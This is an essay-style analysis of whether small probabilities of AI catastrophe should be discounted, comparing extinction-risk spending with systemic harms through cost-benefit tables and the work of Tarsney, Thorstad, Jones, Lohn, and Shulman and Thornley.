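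AI is a harder case than the asteroid YR4. Astronomers knew what to measure, had years before the possible impact, and could watch the asteroid without making it more dangerous. Researchers disagree about what would count as proof that advanced AI is safe, and some of the evidence may come only from building more capable systems. That evidence is still just as valuable, but waiting for an answer before taking any precautions is riskier.

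Kapoor and colleagues have begun collecting some of it by testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, an ability that many forecasts of explosive progress assume. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which is necessary because one failure is weak evidence of how the next generation will perform.

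### Distrusting an estimate is different from discounting it

A person can distrust every forecast and still think the risk is high. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum finds all the available aggregate forecasts suspect, partly because some differ more than tenfold. The writer still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, but calls the figure "poorly-thought-out". Conversely, Monton has no doubts about the probability of 50 tails in a row but ignores it because it is small.

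The two objections are hard to combine. Discounting requires a probability to compare with the threshold. A critic who says that nobody can estimate the risk of AI catastrophe has no grounds for putting it below one in a million. That claim would be a forecast, with no better reference class or track record behind it than a forecast of 10%.

### Replies to the reliability critique

If the estimates are unreliable, they could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the 2024 essay that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of AI as Normal Technology asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk.

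Doubt also tends to raise very low estimates. Suppose a sceptic's argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken and the risk is really 1%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the sceptic's figure. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's general point that when a disaster seems very improbable, possible errors in an assessment often matter more than the assessment itself. They find this reasonable, but reply that it guarantees guesswork, because a model cannot be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong. That limit also applies to the argument behind the sceptic's one in a million.

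Another reply is that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. The $1 billion safety programme would cut the risk by a hundredth. If the government normally pays up to $10 million to save a life, and 8 billion lives are at stake, the programme is worth the money whenever the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. A government that rejects it as poor value is therefore treating the risk as lower than that.

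The government may doubt that the programme would work, or think that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong way to decide, so this doesn't prove that it has a secret forecast. But if it accepts both the method and the estimate of the programme's effect, it can't claim to have taken no position on the risk.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends putting numbers on such risks because numbers make people accountable. She observes that "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vague one. Her example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus community gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while news outlets were still contradicting each other.

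Hickman also imagines a sceptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise their extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. These estimates are inconsistent. A 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 implies a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's original estimate. The inconsistency helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

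Accountability has limits here because nobody will be alive to score a forecast of extinction that comes true. The war in Ukraine, by contrast, settled the question within months. Forecasters can still be held to account for forecasts of earlier events, such as progress on benchmarks, and Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of that kind. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of choosing which events to ask about, in which experts map out the questions whose answers would tell us most about the eventual risk.

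Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge that they look for errors in only one direction by saying that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that those people currently rely on high estimates. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

### Keeping the whole range

Someone who doesn't trust any single probability estimate can use a range instead, which is called imprecise probability. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from one in a million to 10%. The table shows what the $1 billion programme would achieve at each end of that range, and at the probability where it does as well as spending the same money on mosquito nets at $4,000 per life saved.

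| Risk of catastrophe | Programme's chance of preventing it | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 80 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 320 (about 0.3%) | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 | $4,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $125 |

A discounter who sets the threshold for policies at one in a million would ignore the programme if they used the estimate at the bottom of the range, but count it if they used the one at the top. To apply the threshold, they would have to choose a point in between, which the range was meant to avoid.

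Rules for deciding with imprecise probabilities give different advice:

- A permissive rule rejects an option only if another has a higher expected value at every point in the range. The nets win below 1 in 320 and the programme wins above it, so the government may choose either.
- A cautious rule looks at how bad things could be under each option. Both look worst when the risk is 10%. The programme then leaves 792 million expected deaths and the nets leave almost 800 million, so the rule favours the programme.
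- If the cautious rule looks at how much good each option is sure to do in expectation, it favours the nets. They save 250,000 people wherever the risk lies in the range, give or take those who later die in a catastrophe, whereas the programme might save only 80.

A cautious person has to decide whether to be cautious about outcomes or about the difference their money makes. People who discount small probabilities face the same choice, even if they use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate.

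### Policies that work across the range

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they expect to help whatever happens with AI. These include early-warning systems, whistleblower protections, reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures and describes the pair as perhaps 75% allies.

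When estimates range from one in a million to 10%, this approach favours spending that has other benefits too. Suppose a $1 billion project to secure hospital computers would prevent 100 deaths from ordinary cybercrime. At $10 million a life, it is worth doing even if AI poses no risk of catastrophe, and any protection against an AI disaster is an extra benefit. The safety programme in the table has no such benefit, so at the bottom of the range its cost is slightly more than the government would normally pay. The government could start with a smaller version that is mainly research and expand it if the results were worrying.

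This works less well for measures that make sense only if the risk is high. Halting AI development would be a terrible mistake if the risk were one in a million but might be justified if it were 10%. A government that considers only policies that do no harm if the risk is low will never choose a halt, however much it might help if the risk is high. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence asked for policies that also help if the risk is high, which is a harder test. Narayanan and Kapoor partly meet it by advising governments to be ready to change course. For example, they want open releases of AI models but advise policymakers to pursue them cautiously.

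### Lohn's alternative to P(doom)

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the probability. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three different questions about rolling a star have three different answers:

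- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence in favour. One side definitely has a star, so it is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides definitely have no star, so it is 4/6.
- Probability, if you judge by the sides you have seen, is 1/3.

An expert on AI risk could likewise split their view into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. Lohn shows that a probability of 25% could come from (0.25, 0.75, 0) or from (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). An expert with the first split thinks they know the odds, while one with the second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker who heard only "25%" couldn't tell the two apart.

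Two people can also agree about the evidence for catastrophe and still give it very different probabilities. A person with (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) gives it 0.1%, and a person with (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) gives it 25%. They should discuss the evidence *against* catastrophe, because they disagree about how strong it is.

The method becomes less reliable when it combines experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If each expert assigns the rest of their confidence to "don't know", their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If each assigns the rest to "no catastrophe", it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn admits that the formulas can give paradoxical results and that experts may be no better at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probability.

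A range of one in a million to 10% could mean that Belief is one in a million and Plausibility is 10%. There would then be almost no evidence for catastrophe, strong evidence against it (0.9) and some ignorance (about 0.1). Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, which gives a probability of about 1 in 900,000. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 5%. The first figure is close to Borel's threshold and the second is far above Buffon's, so the decision depends almost entirely on how one treats the ignorance.

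Lohn offers no rule for making that decision, but advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the catastrophe happening. In this case, policymakers would use the answers to direct research money to the 10% that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

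## Redoing the ranking under a discounting rule

Accepting a discounting rule, despite its problems, blocks the most extreme arguments for putting extinction first. But if only people alive today count, the rule makes surprisingly little difference to the ranking, which depends mostly on other assumptions.

### What a threshold blocks

The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. The mugger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing a vaccine, but will have to close before it is ready unless it gets another £2 for its electricity bill. Pascal gives the plague a 1 in a billion chance and the story about the £2 a 1 in a million chance. The chance that both are true is then 1 in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵.

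Ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so buying the mugger a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out some other way before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The mugger divides the ten lives by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life, and Pascal buys him the pint.

The mugger then warns Pascal that this will never stop, because every action has some tiny chance of ending humanity. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that the other shop's bright orange packaging might one day put a political leader in a rash mood, so perhaps the risks cancel. The mugger says they won't cancel exactly, so Pascal will need "constant vigilance" and must always do whatever seems least likely to destroy humanity.

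Pascal can ignore the probability that the pint saves humanity if he uses a threshold of one in a million and applies it to *differences* in probability, which tail discounting does not do. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is too low to help, because it is half the probability that the pint saves humanity.

Discounting also blocks the claim, which Kosonen traces to Bostrom, that even a very small reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people alive today. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, reducing the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ saves a billion lives in expectation, but a discounter can ignore a reduction that small.

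With the more conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 saves a billion lives in expectation. That reduction is ten times Borel's threshold of one in a million, so a discounter who gives future people full weight would still let a billion people die to reduce the risk by 1 in 50,000. Anyone who finds this unacceptable needs an objection other than low probability, such as that people who may never exist matter less than people who already do.

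### How many future people remain

According to what Kosonen calls the Small Future Argument, once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds, too few future people remain for their interests to outweigh ours.

She replies by counting the people who might live on Earth, assuming a constant population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. Estimates of natural extinction risk suggest that humanity can expect to last at least another 87,000 years, which would mean 12 trillion future people. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as an average hominin species, there will be 140 trillion.

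She then asks how many future people there must be for Shivani's $10,000 donation to do more good than mosquito nets.

| Cause | Future people needed | How long humanity must expect to last |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Preventing pandemics | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Detecting asteroids | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The Small Future Argument has some force against asteroid detection, and against pandemic prevention unless humanity lasts nearly a million years. It is much weaker against AI safety, which requires humanity to last only 265 years.

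The 12 trillion figure is generous because it leaves out dangers that people create, including AI. But AI safety passes even under a much more pessimistic assumption. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century works out at about 0.18% a year. If that were all extinction risk and never fell, the expected number of people living after the next hundred years would still be about 64 billion, two and a half times the number required.

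This result doesn't depend on a tiny chance of a very long future either. Even at an annual risk of 0.38%, the highest at which AI safety still passes, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting another 2,000 years. The next 2,000 years account for nearly all of its expected lifespan.

A discounter can still advise Shivani to buy bed nets, but the reason would be that her chance of making a difference is tiny, not that too few people will live in the future.

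### When the longtermist case needs tiny probabilities

Even if there will be a great many future people, our actions may not affect them for long. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, studies how quickly the effects might fade. Suppose a grant helps humanity survive the next thousand years. It stops mattering if a later disaster destroys civilisation anyway, or if another intelligent species would have taken our place. If such events occur at a rate of r per year, the grant's expected value is

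> p × (value of civilisation per year, added up over all future years, with year t multiplied by e⁻ʳᵗ)

where p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of survival.

In the published version, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. One buys 10,000 years of healthy life for people in the near future. The other raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He gets this deliberately pessimistic figure by assuming that humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point by working on nothing else for a thousand years, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that effort.

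If humanity stays on Earth, each year has roughly the same value, and the sum is close to that value divided by r. With 6 billion years of healthy life lived every year, the grant does more good only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, r only has to be below about 1 in 7,400 per year.

Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, and even a small chance of the better one can account for most of the expected value. Tarsney assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement, and further small chances to a very stable civilisation and to stars that power enormous numbers of digital minds. With these probabilities, the grant has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the alternative, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary.

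Whether that conclusion is fanatical depends on one's other beliefs. On a pessimistic view, the grant's advantage could come entirely from possibilities with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On a more optimistic view, one might have to ignore probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or more before the alternative looked better. Tarsney therefore thinks the longtermist case depends either on plausible but uncertain factual claims or on a willingness to act on tiny probabilities.

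A threshold of one in a million is above both figures, so it could rule out the $1 million grant even on the optimistic view, but it need not rule out a larger programme. The most optimistic estimate Tarsney mentions is that $1 million would raise the chance of survival by 10⁻⁷. If the effect grows in proportion to the money, $1 billion would raise it by 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the threshold.

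### Counting only people alive today

A government can avoid these questions by leaving future people out of the calculation. The world's population is about 8.2 billion, so a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would kill about 820 million. A 1% risk of such a catastrophe means 8.2 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million risk means 820.

Suppose a systemic harm is certain to happen and is as bad as a million deaths. It outweighs the catastrophe if the catastrophe's probability is below 1 million ÷ 820 million, or about 0.12%. The table gives the break-even probability for harms of other sizes.

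| Certain systemic harm, in deaths or their equivalent | Break-even probability if 10% of people die | Break-even probability if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0012% | 0.00012% |
| 1 million | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 10 million | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 41 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 million | 12% | 1.2% |

The expert panel's median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 10% of humanity, was 0.3% by 2030, or 0.08% if progress is slow. At that minimum death toll, the harm as bad as a million deaths ranks higher over that period only in the slow scenario. The panel's forecast for 2100 is 5%, which makes at least 41 million expected deaths.

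Many systemic harms recur every year, so it would be unfair to compare one year of discrimination with 75 years of catastrophe risk. The catastrophe's 41 million expected deaths, spread evenly from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, come to about 550,000 a year. A systemic harm worse than that every year would outrank the catastrophe.

Discounting hardly affects this comparison. A threshold of one in a million can remove at most about 820 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 820 million people, or 8,200 if it would kill everyone. It can change the ranking only when the systemic harm is smaller than that. The threshold would have to be higher than 0.12%, about 12 times Buffon's, to move a systemic harm as bad as a million deaths above a catastrophe that would otherwise outrank it.

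A critic who counts only people alive today therefore has little need for a discounting rule.

### The panel's forecasts of systemic harms

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about the spread of authoritarianism, a harm of the kind that critics want to put first. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about two in 2040, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

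The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one in four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

These forecasts must be converted into deaths before they can go in the break-even table. The forecasts for rapid and slow progress differ by $24 billion in 2031. If a government pays up to $10 million to save a life, that money is worth about 2,400 lives. Society may lose less than the total, because thieves keep most of what their victims lose. But many victims never report the crime, and a pensioner who loses their savings may suffer far more than the dollar amount reflects.

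Converting the loss of democracy into deaths is much harder. Suppose two countries with 400 million people between them are authoritarian for 20 years, and each year is as bad for each person as losing 1% of a year of healthy life. That adds up to 80 million healthy years lost. At 40 years per death, that is equivalent to 2 million deaths, and a 25% chance of it to 500,000.

If each year is instead as bad as losing 10% of a healthy year, the result is 5 million. The panel's forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid amounts to 41 million expected deaths, so on these assumptions the loss of democracy still ranks lower. It would rank higher if one of the two countries were India, with well over a billion people, and people there lost the equivalent of half of each year.

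There is no agreed way to choose between 1%, 10% and 50%. Some people would refuse to choose, because they think the loss of the right to vote out a government can't be measured in deaths. Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. Discriminatory software might cause less total harm than a recession and still be a more serious injustice, because it repeatedly makes the same people worse off.

The 25% also includes the chance that democracies fail for reasons other than AI. A fair comparison would use only the chance that AI adds, which the forecast for rapid progress doesn't isolate.

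None of these forecasts is close to a discounting threshold. But a consistent discounter also has to ignore extreme but improbable systemic harms. Suppose a campaigner argues for a ban on facial recognition because it has a 1 in 10 million chance of helping a dictatorship rule the whole world for a million years. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction has to ignore this chance too. The campaigner would have to rely on more likely harms, such as wrongful arrests.

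### Cost-benefit analysis without the far future

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. Mostly from Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. Their calculation runs as follows:

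1. A set of measures costing $400 billion over ten years reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points.
2. In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

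About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. That alone is more than the cost, without counting benefits to people in other countries.

The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 5 in 1,000 is more realistic, but they don't derive either number. The measures would break even at about 0.6 in 1,000.

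Most of the money would go on pandemics, such as a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so the overall result doesn't show that the AI part is worthwhile. On the same assumptions, the AI part pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. A programme that reduced the risk by 5 in 100,000 would be worth more than three times its cost. It would pass a threshold of one in a million but not Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the choice of threshold matters here.

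Shulman and Thornley prefer this approach partly because they think the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to build sealed colonies that could restart civilisation, which voters would reject. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what living people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. It therefore limits sacrifice, as many people want a discounting rule to do, without treating any probability as zero.

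### Jones's estimate for AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches an even larger figure for AI alone. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those infected or at risk. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

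How much to spend depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

> s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by their yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, their product is 1.8%, so a country should spend nearly 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

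His full model has these baseline assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years. That would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, a difference of 1 in 300, which is far above every proposed threshold for ignoring small probabilities. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

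Jones also tried many combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged more than 8% of income, and in most cases it was at least 1%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American income at more than $310 billion a year. But Gilson also reports that in about a third of Jones's 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending achieved too little.

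That third is a better argument for a sceptic than probability discounting. Nobody has measured how effective safety research is, so Jones had to choose a range. A sceptic who thinks the research achieves very little can accept his 1% risk and still oppose the spending.

### The benefits of AI

The same rule applies to the promised benefits of AI. Suppose a developer says that a safety law would eliminate a 1 in a billion chance of creating 10²⁴ blissful digital lives. The expected loss is 10¹⁵ lives, more than any safety law could save among people alive today. Someone who rejects a Pascal's mugging argument for prioritizing extinction risk should reject this one too.

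The discounting rule doesn't affect benefits that are more likely, such as faster economic growth and cures for diseases. In slides from later that year, Jones (2025) asks what one-off risk of killing everyone would be acceptable in return for growth of 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the value falls slowly, people should accept a 33% risk. Under two assumptions in which it falls faster, they should accept 2% or less, because the extra consumption would add too little to their lives to justify a larger risk.

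The result changes if AI also halves death rates. Even the most cautious person Jones considers would then accept a risk of about 25%, because that person considers dying of cancer as bad as dying because of AI and so cares about the total risk of death.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a far lower limit. With moderate risk aversion and a 3% annual discount rate, a government acting for everyone should accept an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%, even if AI raised growth to 30% a year. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was higher, at 0.38%.

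Discounting doesn't help people choose between a limit of 0.28% and one of 25%, because even the lower limit is 2,800 times Borel's threshold. They have to decide how much they value wealth and longer life. They should also assume the same kind of AI when they estimate the benefits and the risks. A system that could cure most cancers within a few years belongs to the rapid scenario, in which the panel also expects a higher risk of catastrophe. A critic who dismisses the danger because such a system is science fiction therefore can't count the cures as likely.

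### Why a higher risk can make prevention less valuable

Thorstad, who put the risk from AI at 1 in 5 million, argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk of extinction often makes preventing it less valuable for the long-term future. If every century is dangerous, surviving this one doesn't give humanity much more time. Advocates of reducing extinction risk often assume that a higher risk makes prevention more valuable.

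His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, is worth f × v whatever the risk is. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half of v, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

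Reducing this century's risk can be worth more if later centuries are better than this one. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of that risk when the value of each century stays constant, rises linearly, or rises quadratically.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Straight-line growth | Growth with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
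| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | 5 million v |

The top row applies to people who think humanity is in great danger. For them, the reduction is worth fewer than five centuries, even under very optimistic assumptions about growth.

The main exception is what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will soon be much lower. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 20v, 200 times as much as in the simplest model. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a drop is weak. A longtermist who gives a high estimate of AI risk therefore has to explain why the world would become so much safer afterwards.

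This is a serious objection to astronomical estimates, but it doesn't change the calculation for people alive today. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million of them in expectation, whether the initial risk was 20% or 2%. Thorstad concludes only that prevention may not be astronomically valuable, and he compares it with fighting poverty, not with reducing systemic harms from AI.

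### Ranking policies instead of harms

The break-even table ranks harms by size, but a budget committee has to choose between policies. A larger harm doesn't automatically deserve the next $1 billion, because the money may do little to reduce it.

A 5% risk of a catastrophe that kills 820 million people is, in expectation, about four times as bad as a certain systemic harm equivalent to 10 million deaths. A $1 billion safety programme that removes a hundredth of that risk prevents 410,000 expected deaths. If another $1 billion removes 5% of the systemic harm, that is equivalent to preventing 500,000 deaths, so the committee should fund it first. If it removes only 1%, that is equivalent to preventing 100,000 deaths, so the safety programme should come first. The two programmes do equal good if the second removes 4.1% of the systemic harm.

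Systemic harms may well have an advantage because their remedies are easier to test. An official can check whether a rule against biased hiring software works by comparing applicants the rule covers with those it doesn't. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety programme prevented, so the programme could waste money for years before anyone noticed.

The ranking can also change as the money is spent. If the first $1 billion on each problem does much more good than the second $1 billion, the committee should divide its budget, even when one harm is clearly larger. The results from Shulman and Thornley and from Jones suggest that governments spend too little on catastrophes, but they don't imply that the extra money should come from work on systemic harms. A government could take it from something less useful than either.

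### Premises that would put systemic harms first

A critic can still defend the original ranking, but not with a discounting rule alone. The most direct way is to argue that catastrophe is less likely than the panel thinks. For catastrophe to rank below a systemic harm as bad as 10 million deaths, its probability would have to be below 1.2%. That may be true if AI is normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but a critic who relies on this has to defend a probability estimate.

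Another way is to give less weight to later deaths. At the 7% annual rate that Shulman and Thornley use as their most demanding case, a death in 50 years counts for about 1/29 of a death today. A catastrophe 50 years away would then need a probability of about 3.6%, instead of 0.12%, to outweigh a certain harm now as bad as a million deaths. At 3% a year, it would need about 0.5%. Many people accept such rates for money but not for lives, since a child who will die in 2076 has as much to lose as one who will die tomorrow. Discounting also does little to support the lower ranking if the catastrophe could come within ten years.

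A critic might instead say that governments have a stronger duty to stop injustice than to prevent accidents. If a public agency uses software that wrongly denies people benefits, it wrongs them and owes them a remedy, even if the money could save more lives elsewhere. This is a plausible reason to put some systemic harms first. It doesn't apply to all of them, because job losses can be very harmful without anyone being wronged. It may also apply to some catastrophes, if a company knowingly imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it.

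The last premise is that some systemic harms could become permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a particular distribution of power, set of values or type of institution may become locked in within our lifetimes, and that the arrival of artificial general intelligence could be when this happens. If a small group used AI to take power and nobody could ever remove it, the harm would be far greater than 20 years of authoritarian rule in two countries.

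Most of that extra harm would fall on people who are not yet born, so a critic who counts it also has to count future people when assessing extinction. And if the group's rule destroyed most of humanity's potential, it would be an existential catastrophe. The critic would then be arguing for more work on concentrated power as a cause of catastrophe, and would need to show that the probability of such a catastrophe is above the threshold they apply to extinction.
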